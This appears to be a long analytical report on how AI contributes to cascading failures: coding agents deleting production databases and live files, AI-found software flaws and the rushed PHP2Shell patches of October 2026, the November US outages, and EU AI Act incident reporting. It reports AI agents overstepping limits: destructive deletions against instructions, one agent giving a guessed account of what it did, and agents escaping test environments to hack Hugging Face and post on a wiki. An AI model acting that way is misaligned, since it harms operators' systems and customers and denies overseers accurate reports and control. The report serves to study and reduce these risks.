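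The agent had been working on a test version of the system. When asked what had happened, it generated an explanation that it had guessed instead of checking. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, attributed the data loss more to the setup at the cloud company Railway, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. A single command could erase the data without confirmation, the backups were in the same storage volume, and the agent had access credentials with broad permissions. Crane's account is more useful than the agent's because engineers can check and change those three conditions.

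OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, also mentions disruption to PocketOS's customers. In this short cascade, one wrong command stopped a software service, and the outage disrupted the businesses that relied on it.

Companies don't always agree that AI caused an incident. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's Kiro coding agent had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to a cloud service in December 2025. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI. Both explanations can be true, because an agent can choose a harmful action and excessive permissions can allow it. A company that sells agents also has a commercial reason to emphasise the permissions.

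In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted live files after being told to work on copies and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The test area contained 614 folders that were links to live files. During a clean-up the agent misunderstood what it was deleting and followed the links. It deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, of which 48,218 belonged to the working system. The same agent's ten earlier tasks had gone well. This is one person's account, and the original post is no longer online.

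TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* describes another reported deletion, which delayed a programme's premiere. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a security company that sells controls for AI agents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That count does not give a failure rate, because the number of tasks agents completed safely is unknown. None of the cases described here is known to have stopped a critical service.

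Models also entered real systems outside the test environment during security tests in 2026. Those tests were not routine work for an operator, but they showed that an agent can act beyond its intended setting when technical barriers fail. Telling an agent to stay inside a test area is therefore not enough, and the network should block access to everything else.

### Limiting what agents can do

Narrow permissions are the most dependable safeguard, because they work even when the model is wrong. An agent that can read a database but not change it can't delete it. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which limits an agent's permissions and connections, provides ways to reverse its actions, and requires a person's approval at certain points. However, an agent with fewer permissions can do less of the work.

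Permissions can also limit how much an agent can change. The agent in the September case deleted more than 460 files a second on average. At that rate, a rule requiring approval after 100 deletions would have stopped it in about a quarter of a second. Ordinary software can enforce such a limit, so the check wouldn't be subject to the model's mistakes.

Reversible actions give people time to find an error. A system can keep deleted files for a week or restore earlier settings with one command. Backups have to be kept where the agent can't access them, as the PocketOS incident showed. Some effects are permanent, though. Correcting a patient's record doesn't undo a wrong dose, and restoring power doesn't undo the harm to someone whose medical equipment failed during the outage.

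Human approval works best for actions that are rare, serious and slow enough to examine. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one properly. The reviewer can check only 120 an hour, or one in five, so someone who approves all 600 can't be checking most of them properly. If only the one action in 20 that is hard to reverse needs approval, the reviewer has 30 to check each hour, which takes 15 minutes. Reviewers also need information from outside the agent, such as a direct meter reading, because otherwise the same wrong data that misled the agent may lead them to approve a wrong action.

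When decisions must be made within seconds, people can set limits beforehand. Engineers might let an agent adjust a pump within a tested range and have a separate controller reject any command outside it. This protects against a single extreme command, but many small adjustments by different agents could still add up to a dangerous change, so the system as a whole also needs limits.

Official guidance for industrial control systems favours this kind of caution. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several partner countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. They advised operators to keep people responsible for decisions, plan for AI failures and avoid using large language models for safety decisions. They also recommended sending data out of the control system for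 analysis without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. This arrangement prevents the AI from operating equipment directly, though it can still give bad advice.

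## AI-found software flaws, attacks and hurried repairs

An operator that uses no AI at all can still suffer disruption because of it. Banks, hospitals and government agencies run software that other people wrote, much of which contains old security flaws that nobody has noticed. AI models now find such flaws much faster than people did, and that can start the following sequence:

1. Someone uses AI to find a flaw in software that many organisations share.
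2. The software's developers prepare a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. News of the flaw spreads when they release the patch, or earlier if it leaks.
3. Attackers may use the flaw against systems that don't yet have the patch.
4. Operators install the patch in a hurry, or switch their systems off until they can.
5. The patch breaks something, or people lose a service that its operator has switched off.

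The fourth and fifth steps can happen without an attacker. Because many operators respond to the same flaw on the same day, their services may fail together, a common-mode failure. A cascade follows if other services depend on the ones that stop.

### The figures for 2026

Recorded software vulnerabilities for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, about the same share as before. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the volume to language models.

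Repairs often lag far behind discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found with its AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, in a critical review, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix.

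Checking the reports takes time too. Between July and mid-October, the security team for the PHP programming language published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, repeated or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before judging it. Barron (2026) writes in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that many reports describe faults that aren't security vulnerabilities but are still worth fixing.

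### Why a count of flaws is not a count of disruptions

Most flaws never disrupt anything. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the 100,000 recorded flaws. Even then, they may use a flaw to steal data or send spam without stopping a service. The steady percentage is only partly reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws still doubles if the total doubles.

A single flaw can matter more than thousands of others. Two flaws in PHP led operators in several countries to close their websites on one day in October, while many other entries concern programs that few people use. The total also depends on how hard people look for flaws. The old flaws that AI finds were already there, so a doubled count doesn't mean software has become twice as dangerous.

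The number of disruptions caused by repairs depends on how many patches an operator installs and how often a patch goes wrong. If an operator installs n patches a year and each causes an outage with probability q, then

expected outages per year = nq

Suppose a hospital installs 20 urgent patches a year, tests each one first, and has an outage after 0.5% of them. It can expect 0.1 outages a year, or one every ten years. If it has to install 60 with little testing and 2% cause an outage, it can expect 1.2 a year. Outages are twelve times as frequent because there are three times as many patches and, with less testing, each is four times as likely to cause one.

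Haste can still be the right choice. Let a be the daily chance of a successful attack on an unpatched system, t the number of days that testing takes, d the amount by which testing lowers the chance of an outage, and k how many times worse an attack is than an outage. Patching at once is better if

a × t × k > d

If testing a patch takes three days and lowers the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and an attack would be ten times as bad as an outage, the operator should patch at once whenever the daily chance of an attack exceeds 0.05%, or one in 2,000. AI raises that chance. The Amazon security executive CJ Moses argues that it makes it easier to turn technical information into a working attack, which shortens the time between a patch and the first attacks (MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026)).

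The formula applies to a single operator. If hundreds of operators each make the sensible choice and install the same faulty patch on the same afternoon, they can't cover for one another.

According to *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a conference in November that AI tools were finding flaws so quickly that the company had to release fixes at once, without the careful testing of the past. The reporter Dustin Volz added that companies used to install patches on weekend nights but now install them midweek, when a failure affects more people.

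### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). A community of contributors maintains it, with support from a small foundation. The emergency grew out of a problem the maintainers had known about for two years. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab audited PHP, and a developer fixing one of its findings noticed signs of a deeper fault, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). At the time nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. Every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other software, and the security team couldn't agree on one, a delay the foundation later called "a structural failure".

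In 2026, researchers using AI tools showed that the fault was dangerous. OpenAI and the security company Calif reported it separately on 11 August, and more reports followed from OpenAI and another security company, Wiz. The maintainers identified two related flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

Daniel Scherzer, who carried out the emergency release, rejects the claim that AI simply "found" the bug. On PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), he said the maintainers had known of the problem for two years but lacked the time to fix it. AI mainly helped turn a theoretical weakness into a practical one, which made the repair urgent.

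The maintainers planned to get the fixes to the largest web hosts before making them public. This worked until about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. The PHP project then announced the flaws early and moved the release forward by a day. Someone also published a demonstration video by mistake, which revealed more information.

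Scherzer released the patches at 13:35 UTC on 21 October, about 22 and a half hours after the leak. For much of that time, operators knew of a serious danger but most had no patch. The Straits Times' *Government websites go dark as vulnerabilities in programming language send shudder* (2026) reports that cybersecurity agencies in Europe, Australia, Japan and Britain told operators to update immediately or take their websites offline until they could.

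Many site operators chose to go offline, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). At one point during Wikimedia's emergency work, US users submitted 3,195 reports of trouble with Wikipedia, but the foundation did not link the trouble to the work (EconoTimes, *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work*, 2026).

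The response was especially strong in the Netherlands, where the national cybersecurity centre took its own website offline. The site of DigiD, the login system for Dutch public services, was offline for most of the day, according to ANP's *Website DigiD weer toegankelijk* (2026). Several hospitals took down their websites (Ahli, 2026, *Meerdere sites van ziekenhuizen uit de lucht om PHP-waarschuwing*).

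Some of the disruption spread through dependencies. The company NotuBiz had no sign of a breach but switched off a platform that more than 100 municipalities, provinces and water authorities use to publish official documents, according to Hart van Nederland's *Digitale systemen van overheden en hoger onderwijs uit voorzorg offline* (2026). Stichting Ambulance Wens, a charity that grants last wishes, had its website back by evening but still couldn't open its planning system at about 19:00 (Dagblad010's *Diverse websites weer online na beveiligingslek in PHP* (2026)).

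In a panel run by the Dutch news programme Hart van Nederland, 30% of participants said unavailable websites or services had hindered them on 22 October, the day after the patches came out (Hart van Nederland's *Na website-uitval wil 71 procent digitalisering afremmen* (2026)). The panel may not represent the whole population. These reports describe disruption from precautions and repairs, and none describes a successful attack.

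Installing the patch was difficult. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). WordPress runs on PHP and can update itself, but its automatic updates didn't include this fix. Some of the people who prepare PHP for widely used versions of Linux were on holiday when the release moved forward.

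### Attacks seen and not seen

On 17 October, four days before the patches, Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws against a decoy server it runs to observe attackers. Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaws or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Scherzer said the release managers had seen no sign of real attacks before the patches came out.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that activity increased to a mass scale soon after the release. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass break-ins. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws that day to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws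 Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Without a Global Internet Outage* (2026). The list doesn't show how many systems attackers have entered.

On 30 October Whittaker wrote that the expected wave of hacked websites had not come, although many servers still lacked the patch. Five days later, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) carried a headline describing an exploit that "ravages servers". Either attacks grew sharply in those five days or the headline was exaggerated.

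The lack of a wave of attacks doesn't show whether the shutdowns were necessary. They may have prevented attacks, but Whittaker also notes that the flaws were hard to exploit. Many other countries appeared to react less drastically than the Netherlands, according to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. The best evidence would be a comparison of break-ins at similar Dutch and foreign sites, if their owners looked for them equally hard. Without that comparison, the main argument for a shutdown is that an operator can reopen a website within a day but can't take back stolen records.

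Someone made another PHP flaw public two days after the October patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that the fix was still on its way on 19 November, almost four weeks after the flaw became public.

### The US outages of November 2026

In mid-November, several large American organisations had outages within a week. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collected the public explanations for nine of them, including the air-traffic ground stop of 13 November. The table gives seven of the others.

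| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation from the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other services | A hidden defect in a network fix, with more traffic and less server capacity |
| 13 November | Workday | Payroll and timekeeping software | A backup site wrote data into live databases |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots' messages and final aircraft weights | A technology problem, with no details |
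| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transactions | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified internal network | Scheduled routine maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-in on its website and app | A technical issue, with no details |

Microsoft's failure was the largest, disrupting email in more than 70 countries for almost 24 hours, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). It grew through overload, because the servers had too little capacity for the traffic and struggled to recover. The failure at JPMorgan Chase spread through a dependency, as it also delayed payments between Chase and other banks. United's outage held up departures for about an hour and a half.

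### The dispute over AI's part

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, raised the alarm in *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting*. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on 16 November that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the outages. In *Trust, but prepare*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) called unintended consequences of increasingly powerful AI "the most likely answer", although their list of causes also included routine updates to old systems.

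People who blamed AI had several different explanations in mind. AI could help attackers break in. It could write faulty code, or so much code that human reviewers miss mistakes. It could also find flaws that operators then repair too quickly. Evidence for one explanation doesn't support the others.

There is no good evidence of attacks. Hochstein found none in the reports on the nine incidents, and the government and most of the companies denied that hackers were involved. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft also ruled out AI and AI agents as the cause of its outage.

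Liz Fong-Jones, a software engineer at Honeycomb, argued that the incidents had little in common. She called them a decades-old kind of cascading failure, unrelated to writing or releasing code with AI (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*). The security expert Bruce Schneier said that people see patterns everywhere and tend to mistake coincidences for conspiracies.

Hurried repairs are a more plausible link, and the NSA outage is the clearest example. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, had failed to restart after operators patched the PHP flaws. The agency's reference to routine maintenance doesn't contradict this, because staff often install patches during maintenance. If Clayton was right, a patch for a flaw that AI helped to expose disrupted a government network 27 days after the patch's release,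 without an attack.

The evidence linking the other outages to hurried repairs is weaker. Senator Mark Warner saw "good reason to believe" that they were unintended results of efforts to make systems safer. VandeHei and Allen cite a *Washington Sun* report that bank executives and NSA officials had told lawmakers much the same about some of the outages. Chase publicly blamed a software bug, which may or may not have come from a hurried patch. Microsoft began installing its network fix in the summer, well before the PHP emergency. It did not immediately say what the fix was for, and Nadella's general remarks about speed don't explain it.

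### How unusual the week was

Downdetector, a website where users report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. Yet Walker also reports that the site had recorded three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

The two figures measure different things, because one huge outage can produce millions of reports. Gioino gives a total of 6.4 million reports for the seven days to 17 November, four times the typical weekly total of 1.6 million. Microsoft alone accounted for nearly 3.9 million. Without Microsoft, the total would still have been about 2.5 million.

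Gioino also counted four large outages that week, each with more than 50,000 US reports for one company in a day, and called the 30-day total typical. The later cut-off, which includes Apple's outage, may explain part of the difference from Walker's figures.

Five major outages in 30 days is about 1.2 a week. If outages happened independently at that rate, the Poisson distribution gives a 3% chance of four or more in a given week, or one or two such weeks a year. Gioino reports that two other weeks in the past year had more than four outages. The cluster was therefore unusual but not extraordinary, which fits the view of Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's owner Ookla, that it was "a bit of a coincidence".

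Excluding the pandemic years, Downdetector's US and UK data also show fewer outages since about 2022. This counts against the idea that AI has already made large outages much more common. The data can't show whether AI contributed to a particular outage, because they come from users, who report what has stopped working but don't know why.

### What evidence would tie an outage to AI

Companies rarely publish enough information to settle the question. Nissen (2026) made this point in *Is it AI?* during the outages, and Gioino notes that no US agency publishes a running count of them. An investigator with access to company records could look for several kinds of evidence.

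A change log records each change to a system, when it took effect, who approved it and why. If an outage began just after a patch, engineers could remove the patch or apply it to a test system to see whether it caused the failure. They could then trace the patch to the flaw it corrected and find out whether AI helped find that flaw. For Microsoft, the most useful entry would be the reason for the summer network fix. Because a defect can stay hidden for months, engineers have to check changes made earlier than the last few hours.

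Records of authorship can show whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code and whether anyone reviewed it. That alone doesn't show that AI code is riskier. If AI writes 60% of a company's changes, it will be behind about 60% of the faulty ones even if it is exactly as careful as people are. Let s be the share of all changes that AI wrote and f its share of the changes that caused outages. The risk of an AI change relative to a human one is

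R = (f / (1 − f)) / (s / (1 − s))

With s = 60% and f = 60%, R is 1, so AI and human changes are equally likely to cause an outage. With f = 75%, R is 2, so an AI change is twice as likely as a human one to cause an outage. The comparison is fair only if AI and people work on similar tasks, because a change to a payment system is riskier than a change to a help page.

Traffic records can reveal whether AI agents overloaded a service from outside, if they identify where the requests came from. According to Holt (2026, *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*), the Wikimedia Foundation linked OpenAI's agents to an outage and to unauthorised activity on its platforms in October 2026.

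Comparing the number of outages with the base rate is the best way to test whether AI is causing more of them overall, but it takes a long time. If hurried patching raised the typical rate by half, from 5 major outages in 30 days to 7.5, a month with 8 would be weak evidence of the change, because chance alone would produce 8 or more in about 13% of months at the old rate. Over a year the total would rise from about 61 to about 91, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce. Even then, researchers would need the companies' change logs to distinguish patching from other causes, such as ageing equipment.

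### AI for defenders

Defenders use the same AI abilities as attackers. The PHP Foundation had Anthropic's Claude Mythos scan PHP for flaws and used an OpenAI tool to check reports and test whether the flaws were real. AI also groups reports that share a cause, but people make every decision and work on every patch. Without these tools, the PHP flaws might have stayed in place until an attacker worked out how to exploit them.

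A repair to shared software can protect a great many organisations, and each old flaw needs fixing only once. If AI finds old flaws faster than programmers create new ones, and maintainers can keep up with the repairs, software should eventually become safer. The danger is greatest before then, while flaws become known faster than operators can patch them. Operators also have to find and patch every affected system, because attackers need only one that was missed.

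Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, thinks AI is slightly worse at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. According to VandeHei and Allen, Google reported in November that it had for the first time identified attackers whose AI found weaknesses and launched attacks with no human involved. But nobody can count the attacks that repairs prevented, so nobody knows whether AI has so far helped defenders or attackers more.

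The time between discovery and repair is easier to measure. Calif and OpenAI reported the PHP flaw 71 days before the patches came out. Amazon saw the first known attempt to exploit it 67 days after the report, so the defenders were four days late even with AI's help. Many operators then took days longer to install the patches.

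## What the AI Act requires providers to assess and report

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so whether they must look for cascades depends on how well the four routes fit the Act's definition of systemic risk.

### The definition, element by element

Article 3(65) sets three conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers systemic risk, lists them as "essential characteristics":

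1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. The risk has a significant impact on the EU market. Either the models' reach or the harm they could cause can produce this impact.
3. The impact can spread at scale along the value chain.

The four routes meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Route | Specific to the most advanced capabilities? | Significant impact on the EU market? | Spreads along the value chain? |
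|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in a shared model | Doubtful, because any widely used model can make them | Yes, if enough critical services use the model | Yes, through the products that contain it |
| Outage of an AI service | Very doubtful, because the cause is usually a server, a network or a legal order | Yes, if enough critical services have no fallback | Yes, through the products that need the service |
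| Harmful actions by agents | Often, if the agent can work alone for a long time | Depends on what the agent can change | Yes, if many operators use the same agent |
| Software flaws found with AI | Yes, if only the best models can find or exploit them | Yes, if the software is widely used | Unclear, because operators that use no AI are also affected |

The last row is marked "unclear" because in cases like the PHP emergency, the disruption spread through ordinary websites rather than products containing a model. But the Code treats large-scale cyberattacks as a systemic risk even though many victims would use no AI, so its drafters can't have read the third condition very strictly.

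The first condition is the main difficulty. A model that sometimes fails can cause dangerous shared errors and outages if many organisations use it, even if it is not among the most advanced.

### The dispute over "specific"

A narrow reading of the definition excludes these two routes because the risk of an outage isn't specific to advanced capabilities. A new model and a five-year-old one both stop when their data centre loses power. Under a wider reading, every large cloud failure could also count as a systemic risk of AI, although other EU laws already cover such failures.

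In a statement published with the Code's safety chapter, the independent experts who led its drafting called the link to frontier capabilities the core of the definition of systemic risk. They asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to that frontier. They were mainly concerned about the number of companies covered rather than cascading failures. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts had assumed that 5–15 providers would have duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years.

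The text also supports the wider reading. The definition mentions reach. Recital 110 lists chain reactions and disruptions of critical sectors among the systemic risks, and it says these risks increase with a model's reach and are influenced by its reliability. Appendix 1.3 of the Code includes unreliable performance and the number of business users among the possible sources of systemic risk.

The Commission also considers a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it as one with systemic risk. It presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This presumption helps determine which models come under the duties, but it does not determine which risks their providers have to assess.

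A model's capabilities can also lead people to rely on it. Hospitals may let a model sort emergency patients because it is the first kind accurate enough for the job. If it makes the same mistake in every hospital, the danger depends on its advanced capabilities. That link is much weaker if the hospitals use the model to summarise letters, which older models also do well.

This suggests that a workable test is whether the same organisations would have trusted a less capable model with the task. Some shared errors would pass this test. An outage could also pass, but the argument is weaker because the failure itself is unrelated to the model's capabilities. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the definition.

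### Article 55 and the Code

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. Providers must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

The article doesn't explain how to assess a risk, and the Code fills this gap for companies that choose to sign it. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in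 its objectives that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Before a model goes on the market, a signatory works through six steps:

1. **List the risks.** The company looks for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decides which of them are systemic.
2. **Write scenarios.** For each systemic risk, it describes how the harm could come about.
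3. **Analyse.** It gathers outside information such as incident records, tests the model, models the risk, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".
4. **Decide.** It compares the results with criteria that it has set out in its safety framework, and adds a safety margin.
5. **Mitigate.** If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
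6. **Report.** It sends the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, a Model Report with the results and its reasons for going ahead.

After release, the company monitors the model's effects and normally updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also update the report if people start using the model, or building it into other systems, so differently that the old justification may no longer hold. This could happen if ambulance services in several countries adopted a model that had mainly helped office workers.

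### Where cascades appear in the Code

Four risks are always on the list, whatever the company finds in the first step:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

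An accidental cascade is not among them. Appendix 1.1 gives major accidents and risks to critical sectors as examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list. A signatory therefore has to consider such risks, but it need not assess them further if it concludes that they don't meet the definition.

Appendix 1.2.2 lists cascading as one of six "contributing characteristics", along with high speed and effects that are hard to reverse. Cascading can strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, but it can't replace any of the three essential conditions.

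Some cascades fall under one of the four fixed risks. An attack that shuts down a power grid falls under cyber offence, and an agent that nobody can stop falls under loss of control. But the hospital agent that records 400 doses instead of 40 falls under neither, because it is doing its assigned job and staff could switch it off as soon as they noticed the mistake.

### Deciding what is acceptable

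The difference affects how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the company normally sets risk tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For example, a company might define a tier as the ability to carry out a complex cyberattack without help.

Such tiers don't suit cascades well. A model has the same capabilities whether ten hospitals use it or a thousand, but a faulty update could disrupt a hundred times as many hospitals if a thousand use it. The Code allows other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk and the risk is not one of the fixed four, so a company could choose limits tied more closely to how much its customers rely on the model. It might require that engineers can restore the previous version within 15 minutes, or that no update reaches more than a tenth of its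 hospital customers on the first day. The Code contains no such limits for cascades, so a company has to set and justify its own.

The remedy for an unacceptable risk may also need adjusting. Measure 4.2 lists keeping the model off the market, restricting it, withdrawing it and recalling it. Fast withdrawal is usually safest for a weapons risk, but withdrawing a model that hospitals already depend on could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. The 19-day interruption of Fable 5 could have caused such disruption if critical services had relied on the model. A provider would need to keep an earlier version running while customers switched.

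### What companies have published

The frameworks that the leading developers published in 2025 concentrate on deliberate misuse and loss of control:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 sets thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that does AI research.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and models that might undermine human control.

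None of these versions sets a threshold for an accidental failure that spreads through critical services. OpenAI's criteria help explain why. The company tracks a capability only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The CrowdStrike outage's estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses would fall far short of that. The danger would also be hard to measure by testing the model alone, because much of it comes from customers' dependence on the model.

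The system cards that companies publish with new models mostly follow the same categories. They report errors and harmful actions by agents as model behaviour, not as the start of a failure across hospitals or power grids.

Companies may be assessing cascades even though their public documents don't mention them. The full Model Reports go to the AI Office in confidence. The Code requires a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The AI Office could clarify this by publishing how many of the reports it holds include a scenario about an accidental cascade.

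### Reporting a serious incident

The Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code turns this into deadlines. They depend on the harm that the model directly or indirectly led to:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

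The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the event occurs. Suppose a city's water supply fails permanently on 1 March, and on 20 March the operator tells the provider that a wrong answer from its model probably contributed. The first report is due by 22 March. The provider can't wait for proof, because a reasonably likely link is enough to require a report.

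The first report must contain:

- the start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's part in it
- the company's response
- any recommendations to the authorities

The company later adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that contributed, and any related patterns from its monitoring. It updates an open case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

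The chain of events is the most useful item for studying cascades and the hardest for a provider to supply. For example, a provider can see the answer its model gave, but it needs a water company's records to show that the answer led to a wrong valve setting and that the setting emptied a reservoir. Under the Code, a provider need only report what it knows, and the Code can't oblige the water company to share its logs.

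A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. For example, a nurse might notice the 400 doses before the hospital runs out of the antibiotic. Signatories use information about near misses when they list risks, and a near miss can oblige them to review their framework or update a Model Report. They must also include relevant near-miss data when they report a serious incident. But they don't have to report near misses separately, so the AI Office may not learn of repeated near misses until a serious incident occurs.

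### Would a day-long blackout count?

The Iberian blackout of 2025 had no known link to AI, but it is a good test of how the two-day rule would apply if a general-purpose model had caused it. The disruption was serious, but both countries had their transmission grids back within 16 hours, so it was not irreversible in the ordinary sense of the word.

A reversible blackout probably falls outside the two-day rule, even though its consequences are often permanent, because "irreversible" describes the disruption of the infrastructure and not its effects on people. A stronger argument for including such blackouts is that operators restore nearly every service in the end, so a literal reading leaves the fastest deadline with very little to cover. But it would still cover some events, such as the permanent loss of a dam or of a hospital's records.

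The provider might still have to report it under another heading. In Galicia, three members of a family died from generator fumes during the blackout. If a model had indirectly led to those deaths, the first report would have been due within ten days, or within five if the cause was a cyberattack. A blackout that killed nobody and did no serious damage to health or property might not require a report, even if it stopped every train in the country.

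A cautious company could report anyway, because the Code says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission could also remove the doubt by specifying how long a disruption must last to count.

### The first test of incident reporting

Experts had high hopes for incident reports before the Code existed. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts to judge 27 ways of reducing four kinds of risk, one of which was the disruption of critical sectors. Three measures had the support of more than 60% for every kind of risk:

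- sharing incident reports and security information
- audits by outside organisations before a model's release
- risk assessments before release

The Code now includes all three in some form. But the survey measured opinions, and nobody could yet observe how the measures would work under the Act.

In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required that report but may not require one for future incidents.

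OpenAI agents also wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Constantin (2026) notes that the incident doesn't fit neatly into the Code's categories. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) takes much the same view of the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running.

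Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. A Commission spokesperson said on 7 September that the Commission had received a report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the spokesperson would not say when it was sent. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The spokesperson's statement is the stronger evidence.

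Euractiv also reports that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident, in which its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. Independent researchers made the incident public. OpenAI said its agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

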